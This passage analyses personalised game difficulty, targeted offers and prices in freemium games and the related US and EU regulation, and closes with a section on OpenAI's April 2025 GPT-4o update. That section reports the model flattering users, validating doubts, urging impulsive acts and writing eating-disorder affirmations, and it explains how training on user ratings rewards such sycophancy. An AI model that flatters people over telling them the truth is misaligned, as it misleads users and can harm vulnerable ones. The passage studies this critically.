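The statement also doesn't address matchmaking. A publisher could influence who wins by choosing the opponent, without changing any footballer's speed, and the Electronic Arts matchmaking paper proposed doing this to reduce quitting. The paper doesn't show that Ultimate Team worked this way, but a denial about difficulty doesn't rule it out. Ultimate Team is still in the latest edition of the series, which GAMINGbible's *EA Sports FC 27 has big wins but frustrations leave it short* (2026) reviewed in September. Players of that edition have no published data with which to check the company's promise about difficulty.

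## A randomised trial of easier puzzles for players about to leave

In Electronic Arts' puzzle game, people played more when software chose their boards, but the company couldn't detect any change in what they spent. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses a later trial in a similar game. A mobile games company gave easier boards to people who had been playing little, and they played more, came back more often and also spent more money. The company had expected them to spend less, because players buy help when a game is hard.

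The company, which the paper doesn't name, designed and ran the experiment itself. Ascarza and colleagues, who are marketing researchers, received the records afterwards.

### What the game sells

This is also a match-three game. Players must complete the levels in order, reaching a goal on each within a limited number of moves or a set time. Everyone starts with five lives, loses one with each failure, and gets one back every 30 minutes. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, players reach a "gate" and must wait five days for the next levels, although they can replay old ones.

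The company sells coins for real money. Players can spend coins on another life, on skipping a gate (about $1), or on "extras" such as a booster that reduces the number of colours on the board. Everyone starts with 70 free coins, so spending coins doesn't necessarily mean spending money. The company also shows video advertisements between rounds.

Most new players leave quickly. In a sample of 10,000, 48 percent played on the day after installing the game and 9 percent on the 28th day. Fewer than 1 percent of those who left for good within 28 days had paid anything, while 4.1 percent of those who stayed longer had paid within that time.

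### A rule that counts rounds

Every midnight, the software counted how many rounds each player had played in the past seven days. Players with 20 or more got ordinary boards the next day. Those with 15 to 19 got boards with 20 percent higher odds of same-coloured pieces landing side by side and 10 percent higher odds of special pieces, which clear several others at once. The boards got easier with each further drop of five rounds. Players with fewer than five got the easiest boards, with 100 percent higher odds of matching colours and 45 percent higher odds of special pieces.

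This rule is much cruder than Electronic Arts' map of levels and attempts, since it doesn't predict anything. The average round lasted two minutes, so the rule treated anyone who played for less than about 40 minutes a week as likely to leave. That was roughly half of the company's players at any given time. Many of them weren't leaving, since 74 percent of those who kept ordinary boards played again within two weeks.

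Some players had slowed down because the game was making them wait at a gate. According to the appendix to an earlier version of the paper (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023), at least a quarter of the players had no levels left before the next gate when they entered the trial. People held at gates played about a third of all the rounds on the first day. The rule did not distinguish players who had lost interest from those sitting out a five-day wait.

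The trial ran from 11 June to 3 August and included 329,999 players who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in at least one week. The company randomly assigned about 42 percent of them to the new rule and left the rest with ordinary boards. The records cover 79 million rounds, including some played before the trial.

### Why only some comparisons are causal

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that their boards stay different. A treated player who responds by playing 20 rounds in a week goes back to ordinary boards, while one who barely responds keeps the easy ones. From the second day on, the difficulty a player faces depends partly on how they reacted to the first day.

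Comparing treated players on easy boards with treated players on ordinary ones in the third week would be misleading, because players were given easy boards for playing less. An analyst who did this would conclude that easy boards put people off, even if the boards had brought thousands of players back.

Comparing the players still active in each group on some later day is also unreliable, because the treated group would include people who would otherwise have quit. Ascarza and colleagues therefore base their causal conclusions on the first day of play under the rule, before players' reactions could change their boards, and on cumulative totals for everyone in each group, including those who left.

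### More play and more progress

The table shows the first-day results and how many players later returned.

| Outcome | Ordinary boards | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
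| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Players under the new rule progressed almost twice as fast on the first day, but the rule had a much smaller effect on whether they returned. Within two weeks, one extra player in 50 had returned because of it.

Over 30 days, they played about ten more rounds each, which the paper describes as a rise of roughly 20 percent in engagement, and reached level 44 on average instead of level 42. A regression in the 2023 appendix that adjusts for play in the previous week gives 8.5 extra rounds, or 17 minutes over a month at two minutes a round.

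### How easier boards raised revenue

The effect on spending depends on whether we count by the round or by the day.

| First-day effect of the new rule | Per round | Per player |
|---|---|---|
| Using extras | −11% | +8% |
| Spending coins | −5% | +13% |
| Paying real money | No significant change | +21% |

Players were less likely to use extras in any one round, presumably because they needed less help, but they played 22 percent more rounds. Their chance of paying real money in a given round stayed about the same, and payments rose 21 percent, nearly matching the increase in rounds. The company therefore earned more on the first day simply because people played more.

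The paper's abstract describes the drop as one in "purchases", which is misleading because the drop was in extras and coins, and many of the coins were free. Even the drop in extras is uncertain, because treated players were slightly more likely to use extras when Ascarza and colleagues looked only at each player's first five rounds. People who play many rounds count for more in the full figures, and the new rule changed who those people were.

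According to the paper, players who had passed more levels on the day they reached a gate were more likely to pay to skip it. If progress makes people keener to continue, easier boards should also make players more likely to pay at a gate. On the first day, the chance that a player held at a gate would pay real money in a given round did rise, from 0.105 to 0.124 percent.

This result is fragile. Easier boards change which players reach a gate, so the people waiting there in the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Treated players also started 0.3 levels closer to a gate, a difference far too big to be chance in groups this large. When Ascarza and colleagues adjusted for the players' earlier behaviour, including their distance from a gate, the higher chance of paying at gates disappeared. In the appendix, they still describe the adjusted results as consistent with the main ones.

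The 30-day totals don't have this problem. Players under the new rule made about 13 more purchases per 1,000 players than those with ordinary boards. About five of these were for gates and another five for extras, so the company also sold more help in total, even though its boards were easier. The simplest explanation is that players who stay longer and advance further have more occasions to pay, even if they are no more willing to pay on each one.

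Thirteen purchases at an average of $4.21 come to $55 per 1,000 players. Advertisements add about $12, which is an estimate from typical industry rates because the researchers had no data on actual advertising income. The total is nearly 7 cents per player, though the paper gives 7 cents in one place and 8 in another. The paper also prints the advertising income as 1.4 cents per round, but its footnote and totals both imply 0.14 cents.

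Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, wrongly reports in its summary that easier boards increased advertising revenue by 21 percent and purchase revenue by up to 79 percent. In the paper, those percentages are the shares of the *additional* revenue that came from each source.

### Why harder levels looked more profitable

Ascarza and colleagues began by comparing the game's first 100 levels, measuring difficulty by the average number of attempts it took to pass a level. Across levels, difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with the chance that a player would spend money in a round, and of 0.88 with the share of players who reached the level and then quit. On their own, these correlations suggest that easier levels would keep more players but bring in less money.

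That inference fails because the comparison counts only what players spend on each level and misses how the level affects later spending. Suppose 1,000 players reach a hard level. Fifty of them pay $1 each for help and 300 quit. On an easier version, only 20 pay and 100 quit. If each remaining player later spends an average of 20 cents, the hard version brings in $50 + $140 = $190, and the easy one brings in $20 + $180 = $200. A comparison of levels would count only the $50 and the $20. Levels also differ in more than difficulty, and so do the players who reach them. The experiment avoided this problem by giving similar players different boards on the same levels.

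King, the company behind Candy Crush Saga, had this problem with level 65. According to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a 'good' Candy Crush Saga level*, the level was originally meant to be the game's last, and it both earned the most money and drove away the most players. King's tests showed that a harder version sold more in the short term, while an easier one kept players longer. Xavier Guardiola, a data science director at King, compared keeping these players to compound interest, because some start spending on later levels. His account supports the direction of the effect, but the report of his talk gives no figures for its size.

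### Who responded most

The paper also found that players who had finished the first 20 levels quickly responded more strongly than average to the easier boards, in both play and spending. So did players who were far from the next gate and could therefore advance a long way without interruption.

Players who had been stuck, measured by how often they had failed their current level, played even more than other treated players. But their spending rose no more than average, except at gates, and they were the least profitable of the groups that Ascarza and colleagues singled out.

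Past buyers showed the opposite pattern. The easier boards raised their playing time by about as much as anyone else's but their spending by far more. The paper reports that the extra revenue from "spenders" was more than twice the average, but this understates the difference, because the figure describes a change of one standard deviation and not an actual buyer. Only about 1 percent of players had bought anything before level 20. The regression in the 2023 appendix implies that the new rule led to about 0.3 more purchases per past buyer in 30 days, compared with 0.009 for everyone else. The estimate for past buyers is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. If the central estimate is right, about 1 percent of the players accounted for more than a quarter of the additional purchases.

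These differences affect which players a company would choose to help. A studio that wanted to relieve frustration would start with people who had failed the same level dozens of times, while one that wanted revenue would start with past buyers who were far from a gate. The rule in the trial ignored both spending and failures. But Ascarza and colleagues present their results as a guide to finding the players who will add the most revenue, and suggest that designers pay particular attention to those far from gates. A company that followed this advice would direct its help away from many of the players who seem to need it most.

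### Choosing when a player should fail

*A Difficulty-Aware Framework for Churn Prediction and Intervention in Games* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports a Chinese trial of a rule that could make a tile-matching game harder as well as easier. The researchers worked at Tsinghua University and at Microfun, the company behind the game.

Their system begins with how many attempts a particular player expects to need. For each player, it fits a straight line to past levels:

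expected attempts = a × (average attempts by all players) + b

The difference between a player's actual and expected attempts, D, measures how hard the level feels to that player. A second model estimates the churn hazard, the chance of leaving at a given moment for someone who hasn't left yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β(D, t) + other features)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard common to all players at time t, and β(D, t) is the effect of perceived difficulty, which can change over time. At each attempt, the system picks whichever result, passing or failing the level, has the lower hazard. The other terms are the same either way, so it picks the result with the smaller β.

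Suppose a player's line has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the next level takes people six attempts on average, so this player expects to need four. If the hazard is lowest when D is zero, and we count a failure as one more attempt, the system selects a failure on each of the first three attempts and a pass on the fourth. Li and colleagues don't explain how the game produces the selected result.

The hazard was lowest near zero for players who had stayed a while. In records from about 4,000 players, those past their 20th day had a churn hazard around 2.3 times as high when levels felt too hard as when they matched expectations, and around 2.1 times as high when levels felt too easy. During the first ten days, difficulty made little difference. These are correlations, and a player who is losing interest may also start to play badly.

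For the live test, Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the end of a playing session, so the software chose whichever result made the player less likely to stop right then. Unlike Electronic Arts' system, it didn't consider how a win or loss now would affect play many levels later. The test lasted ten days and compared 14,615 new players under this rule with 14,687 whose game was unchanged.

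The average share of players who didn't return the next day fell by 10.9 percent, and the share who played in the first week but not in the next three days fell by 19.7 percent. Players spent 11.0 percent more time in the game, and their sessions were 4.6 percent longer. These are all relative changes, because the company wanted to keep the actual rates private. If 40 percent of players would otherwise have left after the first week, a 19.7 percent fall means that about 32 percent did. Li and colleagues report no results for spending, so their test neither supports nor contradicts the finding that easier boards can raise revenue.

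The two trials involved different players and lasted for different periods, so we can't tell which rule works better. They also raise different ethical questions, because nobody in Ascarza and colleagues' trial got a harder board than usual, whereas the Microfun system could aim for a player to lose.

Playtika, the mobile games company, has also tested software that sets difficulty. In an eight-day game inside one of its apps, a trained model set how many points each of about 200,000 players had to collect, while existing rules set the target for another 800,000. *DL-DDA* (2021) reports that completion rates varied much less between groups of players under the model. It says the existing rules came from several years of trial and error, which is good evidence that Playtika was already tuning difficulty routinely. But a more even completion rate doesn't show whether players stayed longer or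 liked the game more.

### Helped, or lured back

The case for the company in Ascarza and colleagues' trial is fairly strong. People who had been losing nearly two thirds of their rounds began to win half. They passed more levels and needed no more help in each round, and anyone who reached a gate could see the price of skipping it. There were only 13 additional purchases per 1,000 players, so the great majority paid nothing extra. They got a few more rounds of a free game and saw perhaps two more advertisements in a month. Netzer calls easier boards a "win-win strategy" in Columbia Business School's summary.

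A critic would object first that the company picked these players because they were playing less, which some of them may have intended. Someone trying to cut down would have got the easiest boards of all. Once players were back to 20 rounds a week, the company withdrew the help without telling them. They then faced ordinary boards, on which extras are more useful, and eventually a gate that the company had built to interrupt them. The small group who had paid before also spent much more than anyone else, which adds to the worry.

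The withdrawal also has an innocent explanation. Active players may not need easier boards and might find them dull. The rule would look the same in either case, so it is hard to tell what the company intended.

As in Electronic Arts' game, players had no good way to notice the change. Ascarza and colleagues describe the adjustment as working "behind the scenes". Telling players would have had a drawback for the company, since two friends on the same level could have discovered that one had better boards. Runge, whose guide advises studios to keep such changes subtle, co-wrote the paper.

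Like Electronic Arts' system, the rule meets the working definition of manipulation, which leaves open whether it made players worse off.

We can't answer this from the trial, because nobody asked the players. For each round, the company recorded the level, the result, the score, the time taken, and any coins, extras or purchases. Two players could have identical records showing that they came back after a week away, passed three levels and paid a dollar at a gate. One might be glad to be past a level that had annoyed her, while the other had been pleased to be rid of the game and wishes he hadn't started again.

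Ascarza and colleagues report finding no players whom the easier boards harmed. But they measured harm by play and spending, so a purchase that a player regretted would count as a success. Columbia Business School claims that the approach increases players' enjoyment, which the trial didn't measure.

King has at least tried to measure fun. Jan Wedekind, its head of central insights, says that hard levels can be fun and that some easy levels lose few players without being much fun. mobilegamer.biz reports that King estimates fun from how long people take to pass a level and how long they take to give up. This is probably a better measure than how many players leave, but someone may also persist out of stubbornness or because they have already spent money on the level.

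The company could have learned a lot by asking a few thousand players in each group whether they were glad to have spent time on the game that week. It could also have offered some players the easier boards openly. *Is difficulty overrated?* describes a similar experiment in an educational game, with 10,472 play sessions, in which some players got a random difficulty and others chose their own. If most people who were playing less had switched the easier boards on, it would be hard to argue that the company had imposed them. If most had declined, the result would be harder to interpret, because a win may be less satisfying when the player knows the game has helped.

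## Offers and prices chosen for each player

In the trial of easier puzzles, a small group of past buyers seems to have made a large share of the extra purchases. A company that knows this has a reason to treat past buyers differently in its shop as well.

### How a game picks an offer

A simple system predicts how likely a player is to buy each offer, multiplies that chance by the price, and shows the offer with the highest expected income. Suppose a newcomer has a 3 percent chance of buying a $5 starter pack and a 0.5 percent chance of buying a $20 bundle. The expected income is 15 cents from the pack and 10 cents from the bundle, so the system shows the pack. For a past buyer whose chances are 20 and 12 percent, the expected income is $1 and $2.40, so the system shows the bundle. Studios can also sort players into segments, such as newcomers and lapsed buyers, and write one rule for each.

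This calculation leaves out what players would have spent anyway. If the past buyer has a 12 percent chance of paying $20 and a half-price offer raises that to 18 percent, expected income falls from $2.40 to $1.80, even though more people buy. A studio therefore needs a holdout, a group of players who don't get the offer, to measure how much the offer changes behaviour.

Timing works the same way. A bundle that disappears after an hour leaves the player little time to think it over. A discount offered after a defeat arrives when help is most useful and the player is most annoyed. The software can time this discount using only a record of who has just lost, without modelling how players feel.

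Public evidence for these steps is uneven. Playtika's remark to investors about well-timed offers confirms that it times offers, but not how. Electronic Arts' difficulty patent describes predicting what a player will spend, and nearly all the patents that King and colleagues reviewed describe using player data to shape offers. There seems to be no published test of offering a discount after a defeat, so the claim that games profit from frustration in this way is still an allegation. The claim that games secretly charge big spenders more for the same item is also still an allegation.

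Personalised prices don't always hurt the buyer. Suppose one player would pay up to $20 for an outfit and another up to $5. With a single price, the studio earns the most by charging $20, and the second player goes without. With personal prices, both get the outfit. But if the second player would pay up to $12, the best single price is $12, and personal prices cost the first player $8 more. The studio's revenue rises in both cases, so an observer who saw only revenue could not tell them apart.

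### Bulk discounts that changed almost nothing

In *Quantity discounts on a virtual good*, Levitt, List and colleagues report an experiment with more than 14 million players in which King, the company that makes Candy Crush, cut the price of large purchases by between 9 and 70 percent. Revenue hardly changed.

For revenue to stay the same after a discount of d, players must buy 1/(1 − d) times as much. That is 1.1 times as much at 9 percent off and 3.3 times at 70 percent off. Virtual goods cost almost nothing to copy, so unchanged revenue left King's profit roughly unchanged too, while buyers got more for their money.

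Virtually no additional people made a purchase, and all the changes came from existing customers. Levitt and colleagues found some evidence that very generous bulk discounts put off people who were considering a small purchase. They also found some sign of habit formation once prices returned to normal. If so, a discount can affect a player's spending after it ends, and a test that stops with the discount would not measure that effect.

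Infrequent buyers responded more strongly to discounts than frequent ones, so targeted discounts could raise revenue even if discounts for everyone leave it unchanged. Suppose each group spends $50 at full price, and a 30 percent discount leads infrequent buyers to buy 60 percent more and frequent buyers 26 percent more. Infrequent buyers now spend $56 and frequent buyers $44, which leaves the total at $100. If only infrequent buyers get the discount, the studio earns $106, or 6 percent more, while its most loyal customers pay full price.

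### Sales that raised revenue

Another experiment showed a clearer effect. Runge, who also worked on the trial of easier puzzles, and two co-authors studied temporary sales in a free game. They randomly assigned new players to a version with or without sales, then tracked players' purchases and how they used them for half a year. The risk was that players would learn to wait for sales or take low prices as a sign of a poor product.

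Neither seems to have happened, since more players became buyers, revenue rose, and the researchers found no evidence that players were only shifting purchases to cheaper days. In the Game Economist Cast podcast episode *Should Match-3 Players Choose Their Difficulty?* (2023), Runge said that the team kept the holdout for nine months, although it was already "pretty evident" that sales were paying off. He added that researchers need real influence inside the company or strong support from its executives to run such a test, because the company gives up money while the holdout lasts.

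Nine months is much longer than most of the tests described so far, and long enough to rule out a burst of early spending. But purchase and usage records don't show whether players regretted what they spent.

Sales created new buyers, but King's deep discounts didn't. The most likely explanation is that a bulk discount appeals mainly to people who already plan to buy a lot, while a sale gives others a reason to make a first purchase. The games and their players also differed. Both experiments changed the terms for whole groups of players, so they don't measure how much a company would gain by choosing a separate price for each person.

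### A few players pay for the rest

Ilkka Paananen, chief executive of Supercell, the Finnish company behind Clash of Clans, said in a statement that around 95 percent of the company's monthly players play for free (quoted in Blake, 2026, *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players*). This is consistent with Playtika's figure of 4.4 percent buying on an average day. Neither figure measures how unequal spending is among paying players, which matters more for judging harm.

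Average income per player doesn't show whose spending changed. In an invented game, out of every 1,000 players, 950 pay nothing in a month, 40 pay $5 and 10 pay $100. The game takes in $1,200, and 83 percent of it comes from 1 percent of the players. If a new way of choosing offers raises income by 10 cents per player, all 50 payers may have spent $2 more, or one of the ten heaviest spenders may have spent another $100.

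With this distribution, a studio would need about 430,000 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent change in revenue. Each group would include about 4,300 of the heaviest spenders. If one in 20 of those was spending money they needed for rent, that would be about 215 people, and the purchase records would not distinguish them from players who could easily afford to spend as much.

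### The overlap with problem gambling

Loot boxes, such as the card packs in EA Sports FC, contain a random reward and are among the most contested in-game purchases. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on problem gambling questionnaires, which ask about things like chasing losses and borrowing money to bet.

Researchers disagree about why loot boxes are linked to problem gambling. Loot boxes may teach people habits that carry over to gambling, or people who already have a gambling problem may find loot boxes especially attractive. A trait such as impulsiveness could also lead people both to buy loot boxes and to gamble. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Following the same people for years would show which behaviour came first, though it wouldn't rule out a shared cause.

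The direction of causation matters a lot for deciding whether to ban loot boxes, but much less for judging software that targets spenders. Suppose 2 percent of players have a gambling problem, and 10 percent of those players are heavy spenders, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. People with a gambling problem then make up about 9 percent of heavy spenders. A model that sends its most expensive offers to likely heavy spenders would reach people with a gambling problem more than four times as often as if it picked players at random, whatever caused the overlap. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing about it.

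### Two American cases about buttons and odds

American regulators have taken action over game purchases, though mostly for reasons unrelated to prediction. In December 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, announced two complaints against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. One concerned children's privacy, and the other concerned "dark patterns", interface designs that lead people into choices they did not intend.

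Epic agreed to pay $245 million over the second complaint. According to the FTC, Fortnite's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that a single press could trigger an unwanted charge, and children could buy things without a parent's involvement. The FTC's guidance for businesses adds that Epic hid the refund button under "Settings" and locked players out of their accounts if they disputed a charge with their card company. The complaint's two counts, as *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* sets out, were charging people without their express informed consent and denying them access to their accounts after a dispute.

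Under American law, the FTC must show three things to prove that a practice is unfair: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Epic settled, so the FTC never had to prove this in court. The FTC wouldn't have needed to show that Epic's software learned anything about individual players, because a badly placed button can cause unwanted charges for everyone.

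Cognosphere, the company behind Genshin Impact, settled a case with the FTC for $20 million in January 2025. The FTC alleged that the company had collected children's data without parental consent and had misled players about the cost and odds of winning rare prizes. Deception requires a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, so the agency did not need to show that the company tailored offers or prices to individual players.

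Both cases depend on players not understanding what they were agreeing to. Either kind of claim would be harder to bring against a game that showed each player a clear price and required confirmation, even if a model had set that price because the player had just lost.

### Coins that hide the price

European authorities have concentrated on virtual currency. Suppose a game sells coins in packs of 1,000 for €10, and an outfit costs 1,200 coins. At that rate the outfit costs €12, but the player has to buy two packs for €20. The 800 leftover coins give the player a reason to come back.

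The Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, which brings together national consumer authorities, said in its *Key principles on in-game virtual currencies* (2025) that consumer law protects purchases with game currency that players have paid for, just as it protects purchases with ordinary money. Under these principles, as summarised in Arthur Cox's *EU Consumer Protection* (2025), companies should show prices in real money, avoid chains of several currencies, and not sell currency in bundles that don't match the cost of items.

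According to the European Commission (2025), these principles set out the minimum requirements of existing law, but Mondaq's *New European Consumer Protection Guidelines for Virtual Currencies in Video Games* notes that they aren't binding. To punish a company, an authority must therefore prove a breach of the underlying directives. For a missing price, this generally means showing that the average consumer needed the information and was likely to decide differently without it. As in the American cases, it doesn't matter whether the company ran experiments to learn how to hide the price.

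In September 2026 the network said that "a high number of video game companies" had made no substantive changes, according to Blake's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog* (2026). It opened coordinated action against nine companies, including King, Supercell and Riot Games, and is also examining Activision Blizzard over Diablo Immortal and Call of Duty Mobile. The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026) lists the collection of players' personal data among the issues.

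Industry bodies dispute the legal basis, arguing that game coins are not a "digital representation of value". They offered clearer pricing and refunds for completely unused bundles within 48 hours, on condition that the authorities resolve the legal uncertainty. The network maintains that players have 14 days to withdraw from a purchase of currency they haven't used.

Since May 2022, another European rule, in the Consumer Rights Directive, has required online sellers to tell buyers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers don't have to explain how they chose the price or disclose what other people pay. To prove a breach, an authority would have to show that software set the price for that particular buyer and that the seller didn't say so, which is difficult without the seller's records.

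The rule also arguably doesn't apply when a game shows one player a $5 bundle and another a $20 bundle, if each bundle has the same price for everyone who sees it, because the company has personalised the offer but not the price.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a much broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and national governments can still amend the proposal. The table summarises its main rules for games, as described in Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

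| Practice | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | Allowed, with odds shown and an off switch | Banned |
| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Paid virtual currency | Real-money value shown | Also off until a parent approves |
| Personalised prices based on profiling | Restricted only for vulnerable consumers | Banned if reasonably likely to cause harm |

The rules for under-18s apply if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is a minor. In the leaked draft, which the published text largely matches, minors count as a significant part of a game's audience if they make up at least 25 percent of it (Blake, 2026, *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes*). The ban on paying to progress covers paid ways past artificial difficulty walls, and would probably cover the $1 gate in the trial of easier puzzles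 if that game were directed at minors.

Age ratings can count as evidence of a game's audience, and industry bodies say that in practice any game rated below 18 would count as directed at children. Since June 2026 the European rating system, PEGI, has rated games with paid random items at least 16. Petrov points out that if the industry bodies are right, a publisher that wanted to keep selling card packs would need an 18 rating, even for a football game.

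Paananen also objects to the price rule. He says any figure in euros is a guess because players buy currency "at different prices, through bundles and offers". That is a fair point about what each player paid, and it confirms that players pay different amounts for the same item. But the figure would not be a guess, because the draft provides a fixed method for calculating it that ignores bulk bonuses and promotions. If 1,000 coins normally cost €10 and a large bundle brings that down to €6, a 1,000-coin item would show €10, which is too high for players who bought the bundle.

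Under the proposal, adults would mostly have to protect themselves by switching off loot boxes and features that encourage compulsive use, such as rewards for playing every day. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but criticises it for leaving too much to users. This objection is strongest for heavy spenders, since people who struggle to stop buying may be the least likely to look for a way to switch these features off.

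The act would also change what authorities have to prove. A breach of its specific rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority that found a paid loot box in a children's game would not need to show that it had harmed or misled anyone. The act's general ban covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so authorities would have to prove a likely effect but not intent. This ban could be the most useful provision for offers that software chooses for each player, if courts treat the choice of offer as part of the interface.

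The rule on personalised prices is much harder to enforce. An authority would have to show that the company used profiling, that harm was reasonably likely, and that the company knew with reasonable certainty that the buyer was a minor or vulnerable. The company would not have to collect more data to find out. The proposal's definition of vulnerability includes circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgement, which might include a gambling problem. But a model that predicts spending can pick out such people without labelling them, so the company could truthfully say it didn't know. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from personalised prices. The proposal adds no specific limit on personalised prices for adults whom no one has identified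 as vulnerable.

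## A chatbot trained on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A game publisher mostly has to infer what players think from their behaviour, whereas a chatbot company can ask its users directly. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can train its models on these ratings. The ratings look like a better proxy for user welfare than playing time or spending, because people rate deliberately and can mark down a reply that held their attention. In April 2025 OpenAI gave such ratings more influence over GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, but withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

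### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Both are company statements, but they admit a mistake.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of users.

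Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account gives the weights of the signals or reports retraining the model without the new signal, which would show how much the ratings contributed. The ratings are a likely cause, but probably not the only one.

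The update was trained for user approval rather than time spent. Some companion chatbots are trained for retention, but none of the signals OpenAI names rewards long conversations. A user who read one flattering reply, pressed thumbs-up and left would have counted as a success. Time spent may have influenced the decision to launch, because OpenAI's A/B tests also look at "usage patterns", which it doesn't define.

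### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company hadn't asked the experts to look for it, and nothing in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to the results from the test questions and the A/B test than to the experts' impressions.

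The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded, using thumbs ratings and users' preferences between pairs of replies. If people tend to approve of flattery, training will produce more of it and the test will show an improvement. Electronic Arts' matchmaking simulation was circular in a similar way, since it used the same churn model to choose matches and to determine which players quit.

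OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to the company, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update reached a great many people within a few days. The fault was unusually easy to spot, but a milder shift towards flattery could have passed the same tests without drawing many complaints.

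OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance, because it expected the effect to be small.

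In the shorter account, OpenAI adds that it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change addresses the cause most directly, but it is also the hardest to carry out, because users give a thumbs-up seconds after a reply, while any regret may take weeks to appear.

### How ratings reward flattery

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their new café will break even within three months, but their sums leave out the rent. One possible reply points out the missing rent. Another praises the plan and adds some sound advice about suppliers. A fact-checker scores the first reply 0.8 for accuracy and the second 0.6. Of the users who rate them, 55 percent would give the first a thumbs-up and 85 percent the second. Training combines the two signals, with a weight of w on the ratings:

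reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × share of thumbs-up

| Reply | Accuracy | Thumbs-up | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the missing rent | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The accurate reply wins when w is below 0.4. Above that, the flattering one wins, even though nobody at the company chose flattery and every user rated honestly.

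Training can turn this small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised formula for this step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With only two possible replies, it becomes

new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

where the gap is the flattering reply's reward minus the accurate one's, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Say the model originally flatters 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. At w = 0.6 the gap is 0.1. With β at 10, flattery rises to 40 percent, and with β at 30 it rises to 83 percent. At w = 0.2 the gap is −0.1, and the same two amounts of training cut flattery to 8 percent and 1 percent.

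Training on people's preferences doesn't always favour flattery, even when most people like it. Companies often train a reward model on people's choices between two replies. In the simplest case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result depends on the average log-odds of choosing the flattering reply, not on how often it wins. Suppose raters choose it 55 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. The average is −0.28, so the reward model learns to score replies that correct the user above those that flatter them.

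The researchers took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher and fell on the rest.

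Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but users who give thumbs ratings are rating replies to their own prompts, and they may have a stake in the answer that an independent rater wouldn't.

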